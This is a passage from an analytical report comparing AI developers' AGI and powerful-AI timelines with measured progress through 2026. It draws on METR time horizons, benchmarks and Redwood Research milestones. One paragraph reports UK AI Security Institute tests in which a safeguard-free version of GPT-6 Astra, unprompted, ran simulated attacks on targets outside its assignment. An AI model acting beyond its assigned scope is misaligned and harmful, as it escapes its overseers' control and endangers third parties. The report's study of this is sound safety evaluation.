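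Scorers have even more freedom when a forecast is vaguely worded. Taylor marked Amodei's code forecast false "in the relevant sense" because she thinks the number of lines is the wrong measure. One reader replied that counting lines was a natural way to understand "90 percent of the code". Another pointed out that Amodei had been talking about jobs and suggested he meant economically useful code. Each reading would need different evidence, and Anthropic has published detailed figures only for the lines it merges.

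The scorers have their own views to defend. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for the companies' hype, so he has reason to welcome a result that makes the companies look sensible. But he reports his own worst failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Taylor, who has long doubted predictions that AGI will arrive soon, marked one of her own predictions false because she had underestimated language models.

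### From benchmarks to AGI

Benchmark forecasts can be scored more precisely than other forecasts, but skill at making them may not carry over to forecasting AGI. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group very slightly ahead. Accuracy about the next year's scores therefore gave almost no indication of which group was right about AGI. Two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what a high score means.

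Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or GDP by now. The developers' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected, which shows that customers want the products but not that the products can replace the customers' staff. Altman's mistaken forecasts about agents and jobs both concerned AI's effects on workplaces, whereas on tests of mathematics and programming, even Todd's unusually optimistic forecasts were too cautious.

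Todd's rule of thumb can't settle when AGI will arrive, because it can be read in two ways for longer forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years. If developers' forecasts run up to a year late regardless of their length, powerful AI would arrive by early 2028. But if things take up to three times as long as developers say, as when six months becomes 18, two years could become six, and powerful AI could arrive as late as early 2031. The forecasts that have come due mostly covered a year or less, so they can't be used to tell which reading is right. The rule also applies only if the predicted event eventually happens, and nobody yet knows whether AGI will.

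Developers could make their long forecasts easier to judge by saying what should happen before then. Redwood Research found that Anthropic had published almost no such milestones for powerful AI, so it proposed some by working backwards from March 2027. By September 2026, for example, AI would have to succeed in most of Anthropic's internal engineering tasks that take people many months. The AI research intern that OpenAI announced that month could do some tasks that take people a few days.

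## How the stated dates compare with measured progress through 2026

Independent measurements can show whether AI is improving fast enough to make the developers' dates realistic, though no test can show when AGI will arrive. The best models of autumn 2026 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, and they solved mathematics problems that almost no model could solve a year earlier. They did much worse at work that calls for judgement, such as designing a useful new test of AI.

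### METR's time horizon

Anthropic based its projection for 2027 on METR's time horizon, which comes closer than any other measure to testing whether AI can work alone for days or weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

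p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person and p is the agent's chance of completing it. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. The constant k is larger when the agent's success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. These lengths are human completion times, used to measure how hard the tasks are, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

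The 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and could report only that its horizon was "at least 16 hours". In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

To estimate h, METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails, and the best models had few left that they failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR also knows least about how long the hardest tasks take people. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 long ones (METR, 2026).

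METR added much longer tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks the leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. When METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

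Doubling the length of tasks that AI can complete is easier at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length.

This makes the recent acceleration more impressive. Between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, the horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes, mostly within the easy range, and doubled about every six months. Over the next 14 months, up to Opus 4.6, it rose from 40 minutes to twelve hours, doubling about every three and a half months even though each doubling was harder. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the bottom of its interval, the horizon still doubled in less than five months on average.

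### Tests that soon stopped being hard

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks, covers more subjects than METR's tests. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, so the industry's best models have stayed close to it. Anthropic's models have improved faster, but Naam points out that much of their gain came from catching up with rivals.

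Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Sixteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 3.75 months, close to METR's latest figure. The two figures are only partly independent, because forecasters worked out the rule from METR's results. The index also has no natural unit, and nobody has established what score an AGI would get.

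When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest mathematics test, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated. But the test covers only questions that people had already chosen, with answers that a computer can check.

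ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best model 0.5% in March 2026 and Astra 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own software for managing its memory. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other models. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

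The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can hack without human help. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. In September the institute tested a version of Astra without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards. The model carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, up from 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the model wasn't told to make these attacks, the increase could reflect a greater tendency to attack as well as greater skill.

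All these tests use tasks for which success can be defined in advance. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

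Judgement is harder to train than coding because it may take months to learn whether a research idea was any good. If skill at checkable work doesn't carry over to other work, models could score near the maximum on every test described here and still fall well short of AGI.

### How far the trend would go

The 80% horizon is a better starting point for extrapolation than the 50% horizon, because METR's tasks were still long enough to measure the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, and because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. The model's 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours in March 2026. It would have to double log₂(167/3.1) = 5.75 times to reach a month of full-time work (167 hours), and 9.3 times to reach a work-year (2,000 hours).

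| 80% horizon in software | If it doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One work-year | April 2029 | August 2031 |

Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours instead, which would make these dates six to eleven weeks earlier. The dates are much earlier if a 50% success rate is enough. If Astra completes week-long tasks half the time and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will reach a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028.

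The dates depend heavily on whether the doublings speed up or slow down. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the 80% horizon would reach a work-year in about April 2028. If each took 10% longer instead, it would get there in about December 2030.

The trend could speed up because AI is already helping to build better AI. Each further increase in task length may also require fewer new skills, since someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one.

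But there are good reasons to expect a slowdown. Developers have recently gained a lot by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once this takes up a large share of their computing power, they can expand it only as fast as their total budget grows. Month-long tasks are also slow to practise and hard to mark. And developers may choose to slow down, as OpenAI did in September when it paused some work for safety reasons.

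Even an AI with a horizon of a year might not be an AGI. METR says its tasks are the kind that a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other skills, including driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth but horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

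Those differences affect whether AGI could arrive by 2030, because an AGI has to handle most cognitive tasks. Suppose AI's 80% horizon is a hundred times shorter for some kind of office work than for software, and doubles equally fast for both. The horizon for the office work would reach a work-month 6.6 doublings later, in the spring of 2030 instead of February 2028. If it were a thousand times shorter, it would reach a work-month in mid-2031.

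### The steps that Anthropic's date required

Anthropic's most specific forecast, powerful AI by early 2027, can be checked before its deadline. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out what would have to happen first. He took "powerful AI" to mean a system that could do these kinds of work with almost no human help:

- AI research and development;
- the remote part of scientific research at almost any single company, in most relevant fields;
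- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do this work by the start of July 2027, and he gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. To set intermediate milestones, he compressed the scenario in *AI 2027* so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| By | How much faster engineers would be | What AI would usually manage |
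|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | No figure needed | Virtually all research engineering |

Greenblatt halved METR's 50% horizon to estimate how AI would do on the messier tasks inside a company. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026 halves to at least eight hours, or one working day, so AI was still on schedule for Anthropic's date. By September, it had fallen behind. Astra's horizon of one working week halves to about 20 hours, while even three months of work is about 500 hours, or 25 times as long. At the latest pace of progress METR has measured, AI would need almost 17 months to close that gap.

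The speed of engineers is less clearly behind schedule. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, but this evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Greenblatt also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and METR's findings imply that AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress by about that much. By that estimate, Anthropic may have passed the fivefold step. But AI could also have sped up progress by helping with other parts of research, in which case Anthropic's engineers needn't be ten times as fast.

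Anthropic could be ahead on speed and far behind on task length because its researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The December step requires AI to replace research engineers, and by late November neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had come close to that. OpenAI reported that agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs its trained models. On Greenblatt's schedule, AI would usually have succeeded at a demanding version of that job by June.

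Powerful AI by early 2027 now looks even less likely than the 6% chance Greenblatt gave it. But he underestimated progress in general. By spring 2026, models had already reached the time horizons his trend line gave for the end of the year. According to thezvi, he had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Other careful forecasters made the same mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026, and a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Astra had reached roughly 40 hours by the autumn.

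Greenblatt had said in advance that if progress was faster than he expected but too slow for Anthropic's date, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and Anthropic should probably expect it later. Anthropic moved its date from early 2027 to 2028, which is consistent with his advice.

### What AI gets done at work

AI does much worse on real research tasks than on METR's tests. OpenAI found that its agents' success rate on its own research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours for Astra on METR's tests.

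Part of the gap exists because the people METR timed were new to each project. Naam reports an estimate that someone who knew the field could be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as a week's work might take an OpenAI researcher only four hours.

OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. Its agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is faster than METR's long-run trend, though it started much lower.

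The horizon grew much more slowly at 80% success. Naam now puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google on real research tasks. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's tests are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. If reliability on real work grew as fast as it does on METR's tests, AI would close a 33-fold gap in five doublings, or about 20 months. If Naam is right that it grows more slowly, the gap will keep widening, and extrapolations from METR's tests will give dates that are much too early.

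Gary Marcus also objects to the 50% success rate in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that such a low threshold can't show whether AI is reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Putting both figures into METR's formula gives k = 0.58 and a 95% horizon of about two minutes.

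Going from 50% to 95% success on tasks of the same length would take a little over seven doublings of the time horizon, or about two and a half years at four months per doubling. The problem Marcus raises would then delay reliable AI without ruling it out. METR has found that its 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, which supports this. But it hasn't measured horizons at 95% or 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks, so the delay could be longer.

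Marcus also objects that METR tests only software work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that its tasks seldom involve other people or carry penalties for mistakes, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace office workers. That conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly on real tasks. METR's tests do track something useful, even if they overstate how much AI can do.

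AI has increased programming much more than finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Low-value code and slow human review may explain the difference, as they may at Anthropic.

In research, too, agents can do the work without getting a worthwhile result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

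METR tried a problem with a clearer measure of success, a volunteer project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would make it about 4% faster. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%.

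Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, which left few easy improvements. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer models' small gains are therefore an advance, but AI would have to do far better to take over research from people.

### A verdict on each date

Anthropic's forecast that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 is still possible, but progress is behind schedule. Greenblatt's schedule puts powerful AI six months after the September step. If AI needs 17 months to reach that step, powerful AI would follow in about August 2028. But this assumes that METR's recent trend holds until early 2028 and that progress then becomes explosive. The same calculation gives August 2029 if it starts from the two-hour horizon that OpenAI's real tasks suggest. Anthropic's promise of powerful AI before January 2029 has almost the same deadline,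 so it is also possible but behind schedule.

Whether OpenAI meets its target of an automated researcher by March 2028 depends on which description of that researcher is used. If the length of real research tasks that its agents can complete half the time doubles every four months from October 2026, it will reach about a working week by March 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about twelve hours. An agent that completes week-long projects half the time could pass for an automated researcher under human supervision, but not for the fully autonomous one that The Decoder described in 2025.

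Google DeepMind's claim is much easier to support. Even if the 80% horizon in software doubles only every seven months, it will reach about five work-months by the end of 2030. AI may still lag in other fields, but AGI by 2030 is at least as plausible now as it was when Shah and colleagues published their plan in April 2025.

| Claim | Deadline | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Untestable | OpenAI wrote a loose definition and judged the result itself |
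| Anthropic: tasks that take days in 2026 and weeks in 2027, if the trend holds | End of 2027 | On course | Astra completes tasks of about a working week |
| Anthropic, web summary: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Behind | AI can't yet replace research engineers |
| Anthropic, PDF: powerful AI "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None | Untestable | It gives no latest date |
| Amodei: powerful AI "as little as 1–2 years away" | None | Untestable | He allowed that it might be much further off |
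| OpenAI: automated researcher | March 2028 | On course if supervised, behind if autonomous | Real research tasks are still much harder than METR's |
| Anthropic, *2028*: transformative AI | End of 2028 | Behind | Needs the trend to hold and then speed up sharply |
| Anthropic, PDF's first page: powerful AI | January 2029 | Behind | Same |
| OpenAI: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | End of the decade | Untestable | "Could" allows for any outcome |
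| Google DeepMind: AGI "plausible" by 2030 | 2030 | On course | Even the slower trend leads to months-long software tasks |
| Hassabis: AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | 2030 | Untestable | He didn't say what would count as a beginning |
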